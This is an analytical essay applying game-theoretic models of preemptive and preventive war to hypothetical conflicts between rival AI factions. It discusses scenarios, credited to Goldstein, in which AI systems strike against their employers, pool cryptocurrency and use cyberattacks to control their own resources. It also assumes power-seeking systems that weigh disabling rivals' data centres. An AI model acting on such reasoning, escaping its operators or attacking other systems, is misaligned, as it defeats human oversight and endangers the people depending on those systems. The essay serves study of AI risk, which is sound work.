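# Offense dominance and first-strike incentives among competing AI systems

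## What rival AI systems could fear from one another

Offense dominance exists when the available technology lets an attacker disable a rival with fewer resources than the rival would need to protect itself. Scholars of international politics have long worried about it, because governments that want peace may still go to war when waiting looks more dangerous than striking. Some philosophers now ask whether advanced AI systems with different goals could face the same problem. Nobody has observed a conflict between such systems. The case for expecting one rests on models that political scientists built for states, measurements of today's AI, and a good deal of extrapolation from both.

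Suppose that two AI factions are about equally strong. An AI faction is one AI system, or a group of copies and allied systems, that acts on shared goals and controls its own resources. Each faction has its own compute (the chips, data centres and power needed to train and run AI systems) and is content with what it has. Each can shut the other down within hours, and knows that the other can do the same. No court or police force has authority over them. Faction A is safe as long as faction B holds back, and B holds back as long as it trusts A to do so. Whether A should attack first depends on how much surprise would improve its odds, how much a fight would destroy, and whether a faction that has lost its data centres could still hit back.

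### One dominant system or several

Such a pair could exist only if at least two systems had the skill to plan and carry out this kind of attack, and their goals differed. Their goals would differ if one system were misaligned, meaning it pursued goals its developers did not intend, or if each faithfully served a different owner. The systems would also need to control their own resources, since an AI could not wage a war if its operators could cut its power at any time.

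In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein speculates that AI systems might gain such control by going on strike against the companies that employ them, pooling money in cryptocurrencies, punishing uncooperative systems with cyberattacks and eventually taxing one another. His subject is war between AI and humans, but he means the analysis to cover a single powerful agent, a swarm of identical agents or a union of different ones, because he thinks the structure of the game matters more than the make-up of the players.

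The main doubt about a world of several factions is that the first system to become strong enough might disable all the others before they could resist. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a small model of that possibility in a draft on what they call the polarity problem. An attacker is ahead, a defender lags behind it, and the outcome turns on the length of the lag, the time the attacker needs to prepare and launch an attack, and the time the defender needs to put up a defence. One system ends up alone whenever

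attack time < lag + defence time.

The time each system takes to grow powerful does not affect the result, because the model assumes it is the same for both. If the lag averages 60 (in days, for example), an attack takes 6 and a defence takes 3, a single survivor is almost certain. If the lag averages 15 and an attack takes 30, the probability of a single survivor falls to about 0.3 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean tentatively towards expecting quick attacks and long lags, and therefore a single survivor.

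That tendency comes partly from the assumption that the leader attacks as soon as it can. In more detailed versions of the model, each system weighs its chances. A system that loses nothing if its attack fails should still attack if it has any chance of success, but one that does not know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend. Additional rivals also favor defense, because an attacker must divide its forces to beat all of them and has more potential attackers to guard against.

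Predicting on these grounds that a single system will dominate means predicting a successful first strike, so the prediction does little to remove the worry. When two factions have similar strength, the lag is close to zero, and the inequality depends only on whether an attack takes less time than a defence.

### The security dilemma

States have long faced the problem that A and B have. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes a security dilemma as a situation in which one side's efforts to protect itself make the other side less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but Britain could not build the navy it needed to keep its shipping lanes open without threatening every state that had a coast, overseas trade or colonies. An AI faction that rents more data centres as a precaution, or studies its rival's software to learn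 what the rival might be able to do, would alarm its rival in the same way.

Jervis thinks the fear of exploitation, that is, of holding back while the other side attacks, drives the security dilemma more than anything else. States can usually bear that risk because they are hard to destroy. A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what its rival does instead of reacting to the first ambiguous sign of a threat. People in a state of nature cannot wait so safely, and an AI faction that a rival can shut down within hours would be closer to their position than to that of a large country. A second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate effectively after a surprise attack, makes waiting somewhat safer because it gives the rival a reason not to attack first.

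In Jervis's account, the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage, which he divides into spending and timing. Offense dominance concerns spending, and exists when it takes more than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar of attacking forces. First-strike advantage concerns timing, and is what a side gains, with the forces both sides already have, by attacking first rather than attacking at the same time or being attacked. Jervis finds that the two are often linked, but one can exist without the other. For example, nobody can cheaply shield a city from nuclear missiles, yet a first strike gains little while the victim's missile submarines survive.

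The other variable is whether an observer can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence. Submarines help here too, because a state that builds them threatens to retaliate but not to disarm its rivals. Jervis judged their missiles probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they are no use for hunting other submarines. Together, the two variables define four possible worlds.

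| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous: even states that want only to keep what they have must arm and act like aggressors. Europe before 1914 comes close. | The dilemma remains but is milder, and both sides can often be secure at once. Most of history fits here. |
| **Attack and defence look different** | No dilemma, but aggression can pay. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors, whose weapons give warning. A hypothetical case is missile submarines facing very effective anti-submarine weapons. | Doubly stable. Europe could have had this in the first decade of the twentieth century, had its leaders understood their own technology. |

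Beliefs about technology can matter as much as the technology itself. The leaders of 1914 thought that attack had the advantage, but trenches and machine guns favored defense. Jervis also points to the reverse error. Bombers were vulnerable in the 1950s, and the decade would have been more dangerous if decision makers had understood how strong the incentive to strike first was. AI systems that assessed their position accurately might avoid the mistake of 1914, but they would lose the protection that decision makers in the 1950s got from underestimating that incentive.

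Offence and defence seem hard to tell apart in software, since a search for security flaws helps both those who want to repair them and those who want to exploit them. It is less clear which side has the advantage. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite work in which attackers are ahead when both sides invest little, though defenders may gain as investment grows.

### Why not make a deal?

Mutual fear does not yet explain a war, because A and B could negotiate. Fearon (1995) makes this the central puzzle of *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Suppose two sides dispute $100, and either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30, such as $50 each or $69 against $31. In general, suppose A wins with probability p, and war costs the two sides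 c_A and c_B, measured as shares of the prize. Any division that gives A more than p − c_A and less than p + c_B leaves both better off than fighting, because they share the value that war would destroy.

The result assumes that neither side seeks risk, that the prize is divisible, and that both know there is one true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. Rational parties might still fight because they lack information. If A and B are each certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 satisfies both. They could share what they know, but each gets a better deal by seeming stronger than it is, and proving a real advantage may weaken it. Japan could not have told Russia how it planned to win their 1904 war without endangering the plan. An AI faction that proved its strength by revealing a flaw in its rival's software would have the same problem, since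 the rival would fix the flaw.

Inability to commit comes closer to the case of A and B. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but who would each like best of all to kill the other by stealth. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise to refrain. Repeated dealings do not help them, because a dead man cannot punish a broken promise in the next round. Let p_f be A's chance of winning if A attacks first, and p_s its chance if B does. No division of the prize keeps both sides from attacking once

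p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B.

Suppose that in the $100 example whoever strikes first wins with probability 0.8. A surprise attack is then worth $80 − $20 = $60, and no peaceful split of $100 can give both sides that much. This problem arises whenever the probability is above 0.7. If war cost each side only $2, it would arise above 0.52. An attack that disabled a rival within hours and left its data centres intact for the winner would destroy little, so a slight advantage from surprise might be enough to rule out a peaceful split.

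Fearon doubts that this extreme case has caused many wars. European leaders in 1914 apparently held extreme views about the value of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the range of workable deals and so make other quarrels harder to settle. He adds that if new weapons only make total victory and total defeat both more likely, sides that care most about survival may become more cautious.

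The risk of an attack depends heavily on what it means for A and B to be content. The gunslingers prefer peace to a fight, but not to killing the other without being shot at. If A and B preferred peace even to a bloodless victory, each would attack only because it expected the other to. Fearon thinks two parties in that position could easily avoid a fight by talking, but Thomas Schelling's model of reciprocal fear of surprise attack is the standard reason for thinking they might fail.

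Fearon considers indivisible stakes as a further explanation for war but finds it weak, because side payments, taking turns or drawing lots can divide almost anything. Powell (2006) treats indivisible stakes as a form of commitment problem. Two factions could draw lots for a prize they cannot split if the loser could commit to accepting the result. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that these conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

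Goldstein applies the bargaining argument to AI and humans, and expects it to favour peace less than it does among states. Both sides would struggle to estimate who would win, because tests measure AI capabilities badly and no earlier war offers a guide. AI capabilities might also jump, which would undo an existing bargain. Limits on fighting would be hard to agree on, because AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory for humans to spare in return for AI sparing ours. Only some of these problems apply to a conflict between AI factions. Two factions that both depend on chips and electricity could agree to spare each other's supplies, so matching limits should be easier to find. They would still be uncertain about their relative strength, and either side's capabilities could jump suddenly.

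### Preemption, prevention and predation

A preemptive attack is one a faction makes because it expects its rival to attack very soon. A preventive attack is one it makes because it expects the rival to be stronger later. Both differ from predation, in which the attacker simply wants what the rival has.

In Fearon's account of preventive war, the declining side fears the peace it will later have to accept, not a future attack. Suppose the prize yields 1 in every period and both sides discount the future by a factor of 0.9 per period, so the whole stream is worth 10. B has a 50 percent chance of winning a war now, but only a 20 percent chance from the next period on, and fighting reduces B's payoff by 1. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to B. If B waits, the most A can offer is the whole prize for the present period, worth 1. After that, A will concede only what B could get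 by fighting from weakness, which is 0.1 per period and worth 0.9 today. B attacks because 4 is more than 1.9, even though both sides have complete information and A would promise restraint if anyone could enforce the promise.

Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of prevention. He suggests that a central dispute between humans and AI systems might be whether the AI systems may improve themselves, and a compromise that allows limited self-improvement also allows a limited shift of power. Two AI factions could have the same dispute, since each would have a reason to stop the other from pulling ahead. Safer data centres would do little to reduce this motive, but they would do much more to reduce the incentive for preemption, since a faction that can survive an attack has less need to strike first.

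The argument from fear assumes that AI systems are content with the status quo, but they may attack for gain instead. Goldstein relies on the argument that more power and resources help with almost any goal, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein define the systems in their model as power-seeking. If that description fits most capable AI systems, few of them would be satisfied with the status quo, and the desire for gain would be enough to explain why they attack. The argument from fear matters for systems that care more about surviving than about gaining power or resources.

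### What the argument needs

The claim that AI factions which prefer peace would attack one another all the same depends on a chain of premises:

1. Several factions with different goals exist at once, and none is so far ahead that it has nothing to fear.
2. Each relies on assets that a rival can find and disable, such as compute, running copies and weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), which are also what a state would go for if it sabotaged another state's AI project.
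3. Attack costs less than protection, whether it comes through computer networks or through secret tampering with the rival system itself, and striking first improves the odds by more than the war costs.
4. No faction can count on being able to retaliate after a surprise attack.
5. Each has to judge the other quickly, on poor evidence about what the rival can do and who was behind an incident.
6. No treaty, inspector or stronger third party can make a promise of restraint believable.

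A faction could launch a preventive attack even where surprise brings no advantage, if a rival were growing fast enough and could not commit to restraint once it was stronger.

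## How fear of a surprise attack can lead to a war neither side wants

Unlike Fearon's gunslingers, two AI factions might both prefer lasting peace to even an easy victory. Each might still attack if it thought the other was about to, and the other might be about to attack only because it had the same fear. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Schelling (1958) asked whether this mutual suspicion could drive two rational players to war, or only people who lose their nerve.

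Schelling imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may shoot first because he thinks the householder means to shoot, or because he thinks the householder expects him to shoot, and so on. Business partners who could each run off with the firm's money have the same problem. So do gang members under police pressure, who may kill one another to avoid being informed on, or inform to avoid being killed.

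### A game with a known chance of error

Schelling considered and rejected giving each layer of suspicion its own probability: the chance that B wants to attack, the chance that B thinks A wants to, the chance that B thinks A thinks B wants to. Each probability would be a separate guess, with nothing tying it to the next. He wanted a game in which one known source of danger would by itself produce all the higher layers of fear, if they arise at all.

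In his game, peace is worth 1 to each side. A successful surprise attack is worth h to the attacker and −h to the victim, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0 to both. If h is below 1, both sides prefer peace. Each side also has a probability P of attacking when it should not. P can stand for irrationality, a hidden preference for war or a weapons accident, and for an AI faction it could include a software fault. Both sides know both values of P. If both can see that joint restraint is best for each of them, they choose it.

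A's decision makes a difference only when A would not have attacked by mistake anyway, so A can ignore its own P and look at B's. If B attacks, A gains h by having attacked too, since it gets 0 instead of −h. If B does not attack, A loses 1 − h by attacking, since it gets h instead of 1. A should therefore hold back as long as

P × h < (1 − P) × (1 − h), which simplifies to P < 1 − h.

With h = 0.5, the limit is 0.5. Suppose P is 0.2 for both sides. If both choose restraint, peace survives with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The cases in which only one side attacks cancel out, and those in which both attack are worth nothing, so joint restraint is worth 0.64 to each. The full set of payoffs, with A's first, is:

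| P = 0.2 | B chooses restraint | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses restraint** | 0.64, 0.64 | −0.4, 0.4 |
| **A attacks** | 0.4, −0.4 | 0, 0 |

Attacking a restrained rival would bring A only 0.4, so peace holds. If P is 0.8 for both, the payoffs change:

| P = 0.8 | B chooses restraint | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses restraint** | 0.04, 0.04 | −0.1, 0.1 |
| **A attacks** | 0.1, −0.1 | 0, 0 |

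Now A does better by attacking, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both attack and get nothing, although each would have gotten 0.04 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

One unreliable side is enough to start a war. If P is 0.8 for B and 0.2 for A, B still prefers joint restraint, which gives it 0.46 against 0.4 for attacking. A prefers to attack, which gives it 0.1 against −0.14 for restraint. B can work out that A will attack, so B attacks as well.

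Schelling found that between calculating players, fear of the other side's fear does not gradually raise the danger of attack. If the danger starts at 20 percent and that is below the limit, neither side has a reason to attack, both know it, and the danger stays at 20 percent. If it starts above the limit, it is already large enough to make somebody attack, so both attack for certain. Intuition suggests instead that a 20 percent danger would make A nervous, A's nervousness would make B more dangerous, and the danger would creep up to 30 percent and then to 50.

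The same holds when the players take turns, each free to attack until somebody does. The outcome then depends on the total chance of a mistaken attack over the remaining turns. A 1 percent chance per turn adds up to about 63 percent over a hundred turns, well past the limit, so whoever moves first attacks at once. If the total chance is fixed, spreading it over more turns makes no difference. AI factions might make far more decisions in a day than governments do, so it would matter a good deal whether their faults arose per decision or per unit of time.

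The limit of 1 − h also depends on the tidy assumption that the victim loses exactly what the attacker gains. Schelling gives a more general condition:

P / (1 − P) < cost of attacking needlessly / cost of failing to attack in time.

For an AI faction that would not survive a surprise attack, the second loss could be very large. If a successful surprise attack is worth 0.9 and suffering one is worth −9, the two losses are 0.1 and 9, and the limit on P falls to about 1.1 percent. A 2 percent chance of a mistaken attack would then be enough to cause a war between factions that both prefer peace to victory.

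In this game, a side can benefit from being unable to surprise its rival. If P is 0.6 for B and 0.2 for A, and h is again 0.5, A prefers to attack, B foresees this, and both end up with 0. If A could not surprise B, it would get 0 from attacking and 0.08 from holding back, so both sides would hold back. Schelling later proposed ways for rivals to limit their own capacity for surprise.

### Players who react instead of deciding

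A true spiral does appear if fear directly changes the odds that a player will attack, instead of being one factor in a decision about whether to attack. As the householder grows more frightened, his finger tightens on the trigger. The burglar sees this and tightens his own, and both become more likely to shoot though neither has decided to. Players who calculate can end up in the same position if they rely on an imperfect warning system and set it to react sooner as the danger grows.

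Schelling also describes a body that decides by vote, a case that may fit some AI factions better. Such a body can become gradually more likely to attack. If its members tolerate different levels of danger, and chance affects who turns up, each rise in the danger adds votes for war and makes a majority more likely. A faction of several allied systems might work like this. So might a single model that picks its actions partly at random, with odds that depend on its recent input.

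He also notes that the standoff would be less tense if the householder knew the burglar's ammunition might be wet. Factions with untested attack software would be in a similar position, since each could hope that its rival's attack would fail.

### When each side sees the situation slightly differently

Peace below the limit depends on each player being sure that the other will choose it when it is best for both. Schelling admitted that this is doubtful when peace is only a little better than a successful surprise attack. One side might attack to be safe, or because it feared that the other would attack to be safe.

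Chassang and Padro i Miquel modelled that doubt in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (2008). Two groups decide in every period whether to attack, and war begins if either does. A group gets F if it strikes first, W if both strike at once and S if it is struck while peaceful, where F > W > S. Peace gives each group a benefit in every period, and V is the value of receiving that benefit for ever. F − V measures the temptation to attack a peaceful neighbour, and W − S measures what a group gains by attacking a neighbour that is about to attack.

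If both groups know all the payoffs, and each knows that the other knows them, peace can last as long as V is at least as large as F. W and S don't affect this condition, because a group that expects peace to last doesn't worry about being struck. Mutual attack is always possible too, since each group would rather strike than be struck, so the condition doesn't guarantee peace.

The authors then let the value of peace vary a little from one period to the next, and give each group its own slightly inaccurate reading of it. Each group holds back when its reading is above some cut-off. Consider a group whose reading falls exactly on the cut-off. It cannot tell whether its neighbour's reading is a shade higher or a shade lower, so it has to treat an attack as about as likely as not. Restraint is then worth (V + S)/2 and attacking is worth (F + W)/2, and in the symmetric case peace can last only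 if

V − F > W − S.

Strategic risk is the risk that the other side attacks because it reads the situation slightly differently. More accurate readings do not remove this risk. However small the error, a group whose reading is at the cut-off for attacking cannot tell whether the other group's reading is above or below it.

Suppose V = 10, F = 8, W = 3 and S = 0. With common knowledge, peace can last because V is greater than F. Under strategic risk it fails because V − F is 2, which is less than W − S, which is 3. A group with these payoffs would risk restraint only if it put the chance of an attack below 40 percent. If a group that is struck first can save something, so that S rises to 1.5, then W − S falls to 1.5 and peace can last even under strategic risk. The group would now tolerate a chance of attack of up to 57 percent, although nobody's gain from striking first has changed. Backups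 and spare data centres could raise S for an AI faction even if they gave it no new means of attack.

For the four payoffs in Schelling's game, the condition becomes 1 − h > h, so peace requires h to be below 0.5 even if nobody ever attacks by mistake. Schelling's own example uses h = 0.5, which is exactly at the threshold.

### More weapons, and unequal ones

Chassang and Padro i Miquel wanted to explain why nuclear weapons seem to have kept the superpowers from fighting each other directly, while semi-automatic rifles, according to many observers, have fuelled civil wars in Africa. When both sides add weapons, every kind of war gets worse, which lowers the payoffs from attacking first (F), from both sides attacking at once (W) and from being attacked by surprise (S). With common knowledge, this always helps peace, because only F matters. Under strategic risk, it helps only if F + W − S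 falls, and that sum can rise if the new weapons hurt the victim of a surprise attack much more than they hurt anyone else.

The numbers below are invented, with V = 10 throughout, but they follow the pattern the authors describe.

| Weapons on each side | F | W | S | V − F | W − S | Peace under strategic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 8 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | Can last |
| More | 7.5 | 2.5 | −1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | Fails |
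| Overwhelming | 1 | −4 | −4.5 | 9 | 0.5 | Can last |

The middle row comes about because surprise makes the attacker's weapons more effective. If damage rises steeply once an attack reaches a certain size, the victim of a surprise attack is the first to suffer that steep rise as arsenals grow. With still larger arsenals, both sides suffer it, and who fired first hardly matters. The peaceful bottom row depends on the assumption that the gap between W and S is smallest when arsenals are very large. That is reasonable for hydrogen bombs. It is much less clear for software that shuts down a rival's data centres before the rival can respond, since more of it might make the first strike more complete and could leave AI factions stuck in the middle row.

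The results on unequal strength are less intuitive. With common knowledge, inequality always makes peace harder, because the stronger side is more tempted to attack. Under strategic risk both sides' fears count, and the condition becomes

(V − F_A) × (V − F_B) > (W_A − S_A) × (W_B − S_B).

The right-hand side is a product because each side's fear makes the other's more serious. For the two equal groups from before, with V = 10, F = 8, W = 3 and S = 0, the left side is 2 × 2 = 4 and the right side is 3 × 3 = 9, so peace fails. Suppose instead that A is far stronger, so that F, W and S are 8.5, 7.5 and 6.5 for A but 2, 0.5 and −0.5 for B. The left side becomes 1.5 × 8 = 12 and the right side 1 × 1 = 1. Peace can last because A has little to fear from being struck and B has little to gain by striking.

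Unequal strength stops helping to keep the peace once the weaker side can no longer deter an attack. If A's payoff from striking first rose above 10, it would attack even if it had no fear of being attacked. Chassang and Padro i Miquel conclude that restrained superiority may be the most peaceful arrangement, and that outsiders who try to equalize the two sides may do harm. Two AI factions of about equal strength, each able to disable the other, may therefore be close to the worst case for wars that start from fear. A much stronger faction would be less afraid, but if it could disable its rival while losing almost nothing, the rival's safety would depend on what the stronger faction wanted.

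Outside help can also reduce fear, even when it comes late. With common knowledge, an outsider's promise to stop the fighting after a delay encourages attacks, because it spares the attacker a long war. Under strategic risk, the promise also reduces fear by limiting what a victim stands to lose. In the model, it favours peace if the victim's position would otherwise keep getting worse compared with the attacker's. If victims can fight back effectively as the war goes on, only early help favours peace.

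### Doubt about what the other side wants

In both of these models, each side knows more or less what the other wants. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) drops that assumption. Two governments decide at the same moment whether to buy new weapons, and neither can see the other's cost of doing so, which may include moral or political reluctance as well as money. A government that stays unarmed while its rival arms loses d, and one that arms alone gains a small advantage, µ. Every possible cost is below d, so every government would rather arm than be the only one unarmed. Nearly all would most prefer that nobody armed. The exceptions are governments whose cost is below µ, which arm whatever they expect the other to do.

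Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, with d = 12 and µ = 0.1. One government in a hundred always arms. Governments with slightly higher costs know this, and a 1 percent chance of losing 12 is enough to make those with costs below about 0.22 arm too. So 2.2 percent of governments will arm. That raises the danger for those with slightly higher costs, so the share rises to 3.6 percent, then 5.3, and reaches 100 after seventeen such steps. Every government arms, and none has made a mistake, although 99 percent would have preferred that nobody armed.

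The contagion reaches everyone if, for every cost c, the share of governments with costs at or below c, multiplied by d, is at least c. It stalls when low costs are rare. For example, if the share with costs below c were (c/10)² instead of c/10, one government in 10,000 would always arm and hardly any others would follow. It also fails to start if everyone knows one side's cost, or if there are only a few types of government and the aggressive ones are rare, because then no government is close enough to arming for a small danger to change its decision.

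Baliga and Sjöström say that their model can also describe the decision to start a war. The governments that always arm would then correspond to AI factions that want war for its own sake. A small suspicion that the other faction is one of these could be enough to cause war, provided there was also enough doubt about all the milder types. This resembles the spiral that did not appear in Schelling's game, where a known 20 percent danger stayed at 20 percent. The results differ because the hidden types in Baliga and Sjöström's model form an unbroken range, so at every step some type is just barely willing to hold back.

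Talking does not easily prevent a fight between two parties who both prefer peace, although Fearon thought it would. Every type of party wants its rival to stay unarmed and will say whatever brings that about, so if all of them announce that they are peaceful, the announcement carries no information. Baliga and Sjöström prove that talk can still work. In their equilibrium, the most peaceful and the most aggressive types both call themselves doves, while those in between call themselves hawks. Two hawks then stay unarmed. Two doves also stay unarmed, unless one of them is secretly aggressive. A hawk and a dove both arm. The in-between types are willing to call themselves hawks because they care most about matching what the other side does, and a hawkish message lets them know for certain what that will be. This leaves a gap in the range of types among the doves, which stops fear from spreading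 from the aggressive types to the peaceful ones. If the most aggressive types are rare enough, the chance of an arms race drops from certainty to nearly zero.

That is encouraging for AI factions, which could presumably exchange messages easily. But the authors warn that their result does not apply to starting wars when the perceived advantage of moving first is large. A player who would strike even a peaceful opponent has reason to attack whatever the opponent does, and talk does not remove that reason. Talk also cannot prevent false alarms from a bad warning system.

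Whether one side's fear increases the other's depends on military technology. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2017) models two sides that can each challenge the other over a disputed territory. If only one does, the other can concede, but if both do, they fight. When the losses from fighting are small and the first mover has a large advantage, each side becomes more aggressive the more aggression it expects. Otherwise the game resembles Chicken, in which each side is more inclined to yield if it expects the other to press on, and wars result from failed deterrence. Increasing the losses from a low level makes challenges more tempting, because each side becomes more willing to concede. Only very high losses prevent challenges.

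In the model, when war does little damage, each side's fear of attack increases the other's, but only if both mind losing territory more than they enjoy gaining the same amount. If the two sides start with equal shares and lack this aversion, the payoffs produce a version of Chicken, however little damage war does. So even if a war between AI factions ended within hours and destroyed little, the model's prediction would depend on whether they had this aversion, and nobody knows whether an AI faction would care less about its hundredth data centre than about its first.

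### Fear of a stronger rival later

A faction that feels safe today may still expect to be weaker next year. Suppose that A and B will divide a prize worth 1, but only after a shift of power towards A. B would win a war today with probability p, and its chance will then fall by Δ. War costs the two sides c_A and c_B, and A cannot compensate B in advance. By attacking now, B gets p − c_B. If B waits, A will concede at most B's reduced chance of winning plus the cost that A saves by not fighting, which is p − Δ + c_A. B therefore attacks if

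Δ > c_A + c_B.

If B's chance of winning will fall from 60 to 30 percent and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, attacking now is worth 0.5 to B and waiting is worth at most 0.4. If its chance will fall only to 45 percent, waiting can be worth up to 0.55, so a deal is possible.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a more general condition that accounts for concessions the rising side can make to avoid war. It treats the prize as a stream of benefits. The rising side can offer all of today's benefits, plus any future benefits it could not secure for itself by fighting later. If that total is less than the declining side can get by fighting now, bargaining breaks down.

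In Fearon's earlier example, B's chance of winning was about to fall from 50 to 20 percent, and fighting at once was worth 4 to B. Suppose war reduces A's payoff by 1, as it does B's. In the next period A will be able to secure 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 by force, so it cannot credibly promise B more than the remaining 3, which are worth 2.7 today. Today's benefits of 1 bring A's best offer to 3.7, which is less than 4, so B attacks. If B's chance were going to fall only to 30 percent, A could offer up to 4.6, which is more than B would get by fighting. In Powell's terms, war follows when power shifts in a single period by more than the surplus the two sides save by staying at peace.

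The pace of the shift therefore matters as much as its size. If the same fall from 50 to 20 percent were spread over several periods, a deal could be possible in each one. AI factions that could renegotiate every few minutes might handle a gradual change in relative strength better than governments that meet twice a year. Frequent talks would help little if the change were sudden, for example if a new training method doubled one side's abilities overnight.

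The condition Δ > c_A + c_B has the same form as Fearon's condition for preemptive war, which is that the gain from surprise exceeds the combined costs of fighting. Powell argues that the mechanism is also the same. In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's (2007) account of his argument, a side that does not strike first lets the advantage pass to its opponent, which amounts to a large and rapid shift of power.

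Payments could still prevent war. *Bargaining and War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2013) reviews models in which two sides that cannot make binding promises still avoid war, as long as both are fully informed and can pay each other enough. Payments can fail if the sum needed exceeds what the payer currently produces, or if even a small payment makes the recipient much more likely to win a later war. Paying in compute would risk the second problem, because compute is both wealth and a means to fight. A rising faction could hand over chips to slow its own rise, but it would refuse if a modest transfer gave its rival the advantage in a later war.

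*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the commitment problem to states competing to build superintelligent AI. It argues that the problem would be particularly severe because the first country to succeed might outgrow the rest of the world, invent decisive new weapons or undermine its rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear missiles. In the simple condition, Δ would then nearly equal p, so only the prospect of a ruinous war would deter the country falling behind from attacking. Two AI factions would have the same problem if one expected the other to improve itself too far to be caught, but nobody has measured how large or sudden such a lead would be.

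### Which assumptions would carry over to AI systems

Schelling's calm result holds only if each side knows how likely the other is to attack by mistake. Governments can only guess at this. An AI faction with a stolen copy of its rival's weights might estimate it better, because it could run the copy through thousands of invented crises and count the attacks. But the copy might behave differently in a test than the rival would in a real crisis, and the rival could reasonably take the theft as preparation for an attack.

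The models only partly support the idea that similarity between the factions would help prevent war. Systems trained on much the same data could have similar goals and ways of reasoning. If each faction were nearly certain of what the other wanted, the contagion that Baliga and Sjöström describe would not start. But they also note that strongly correlated preferences can leave war as the only outcome. The situation is similar in Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model, where both sides see almost the same facts, and small differences in how they interpret them are enough to prevent peace if W − S is large.

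All these models treat an attack as all-out, so neither side can probe, apologise, or do a little damage and stop. Computer attacks vary in scale, and a faction that could take down one server as a warning would have options that the models leave out. Small attacks might let two factions learn about each other without doing much damage, but they might also be indistinguishable from the start of a large one.

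The models also assume that players follow the reasoning to its end. In the example with costs between 0 and 10, somebody with a cost of 9 arms only after working through more than a dozen steps about what others will do. People may often avoid such wars because they stop after two or three steps. Schelling remarks that time and intellectual stamina limit how many layers of suspicion a player can estimate. A capable AI system would have plenty of both, and might reach a violent conclusion that a human negotiator would not. It might equally see that its rival was reasoning in the same way and look for a way to avoid war, such as the exchange of messages described above. The models cannot show which is more likely, because they assume that players reason this way and derive only the outcome.

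## What states, people and language models do when striking first pays

Formal models of preemption assume that each side works out what the other fears and acts accordingly. Evidence on whether real decision-makers behave this way comes from past wars, laboratory games with volunteers, and crises simulated with language models. None of it comes from AI systems defending themselves.

### Why so few wars have been preemptive

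In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter counted only three preemptive wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950, and the war that Israel began in 1967. Counts that also include preventive wars reach roughly a fifth to a third of major wars, depending on how they classify doubtful cases. Fear that a rival would grow stronger therefore seems to have started many more wars than fear of an attack within days.

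Reiter thought that the political damage from shooting first usually outweighs the military gain. A government that attacks looks like the aggressor and may lose allies it needs. In October 1973 Israel's leaders had several hours' warning that Egypt and Syria were about to attack, but held back, partly to keep American support. Game Theory 101's course notes *Preemptive War* give a simpler reason for restraint, that the advantage of striking first rarely exceeds the losses from fighting.

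Either reason might not apply to AI factions, which might destroy little by attacking and have no allies to lose. But a faction that depended on other AI systems or on humans for chips and electricity would still have to consider how they would view an attack.

Reiter's count of preemptive wars also doesn't show how dangerous a first-strike advantage is when one exists, because it omits crises in which the attacker had a large advantage but war didn't follow. Three wars would mean that 30 percent of crises with such an advantage ended in war if there had been ten since 1816, but only 1 percent if there had been three hundred.

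Such crises may be rare because governments know the danger. They can avoid provoking a rival that has reason to shoot first, or change their forces so that a surprise attack would gain less, as the superpowers did when they put missiles in submarines. Either response would keep preemptive wars rare even if fear of being struck first were a strong motive to attack. The historical record should reassure AI factions only if they have similar ways to make themselves safer and enough time to use them.

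### People who strike out of fear

Laboratory games avoid this problem because the experimenter creates the opportunity to strike and can record how people respond. In Abbink and de Haan (2014), *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, two players build up earnings over many rounds, and in any round either can "deactivate" the other. The victim loses all earnings to date, earns far less from then on, and can no longer deactivate the attacker, so a strike is both hostile and self-protective.

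Abbink and de Haan ran four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of the other player's spite, and trust. They found no pure spite, but players strongly feared it, which is close to the situation of Schelling's burglar and householder. Trust between the players could reduce hostility considerably.

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, designed a simpler game in which neither player has an incentive to attack the other. A strike costs the attacker a little and the victim much more. Suppose, with invented amounts, that both players start with $10 and keep it if neither strikes. A strike costs the attacker $1 and the victim $6, and whoever strikes first disarms the other. If q is the chance that the other player will strike, waiting is worth $10 − $6q and striking first is worth $9. A player who cares only about money should therefore strike only if q is above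 one in six.

A significant proportion of the participants struck anyway, which could have been out of fear or spite. Fear cannot explain attacks on an opponent who is unable to strike, so those attacks must have another cause. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), which used the same game with 176 people, found that fear led to attacks and spite did not. *The Preemptive Strike Game*, Simunovic's thesis on these experiments, adds that people will pay to strike even when it is unreasonable to expect an attack and they would earn more by staying passive.

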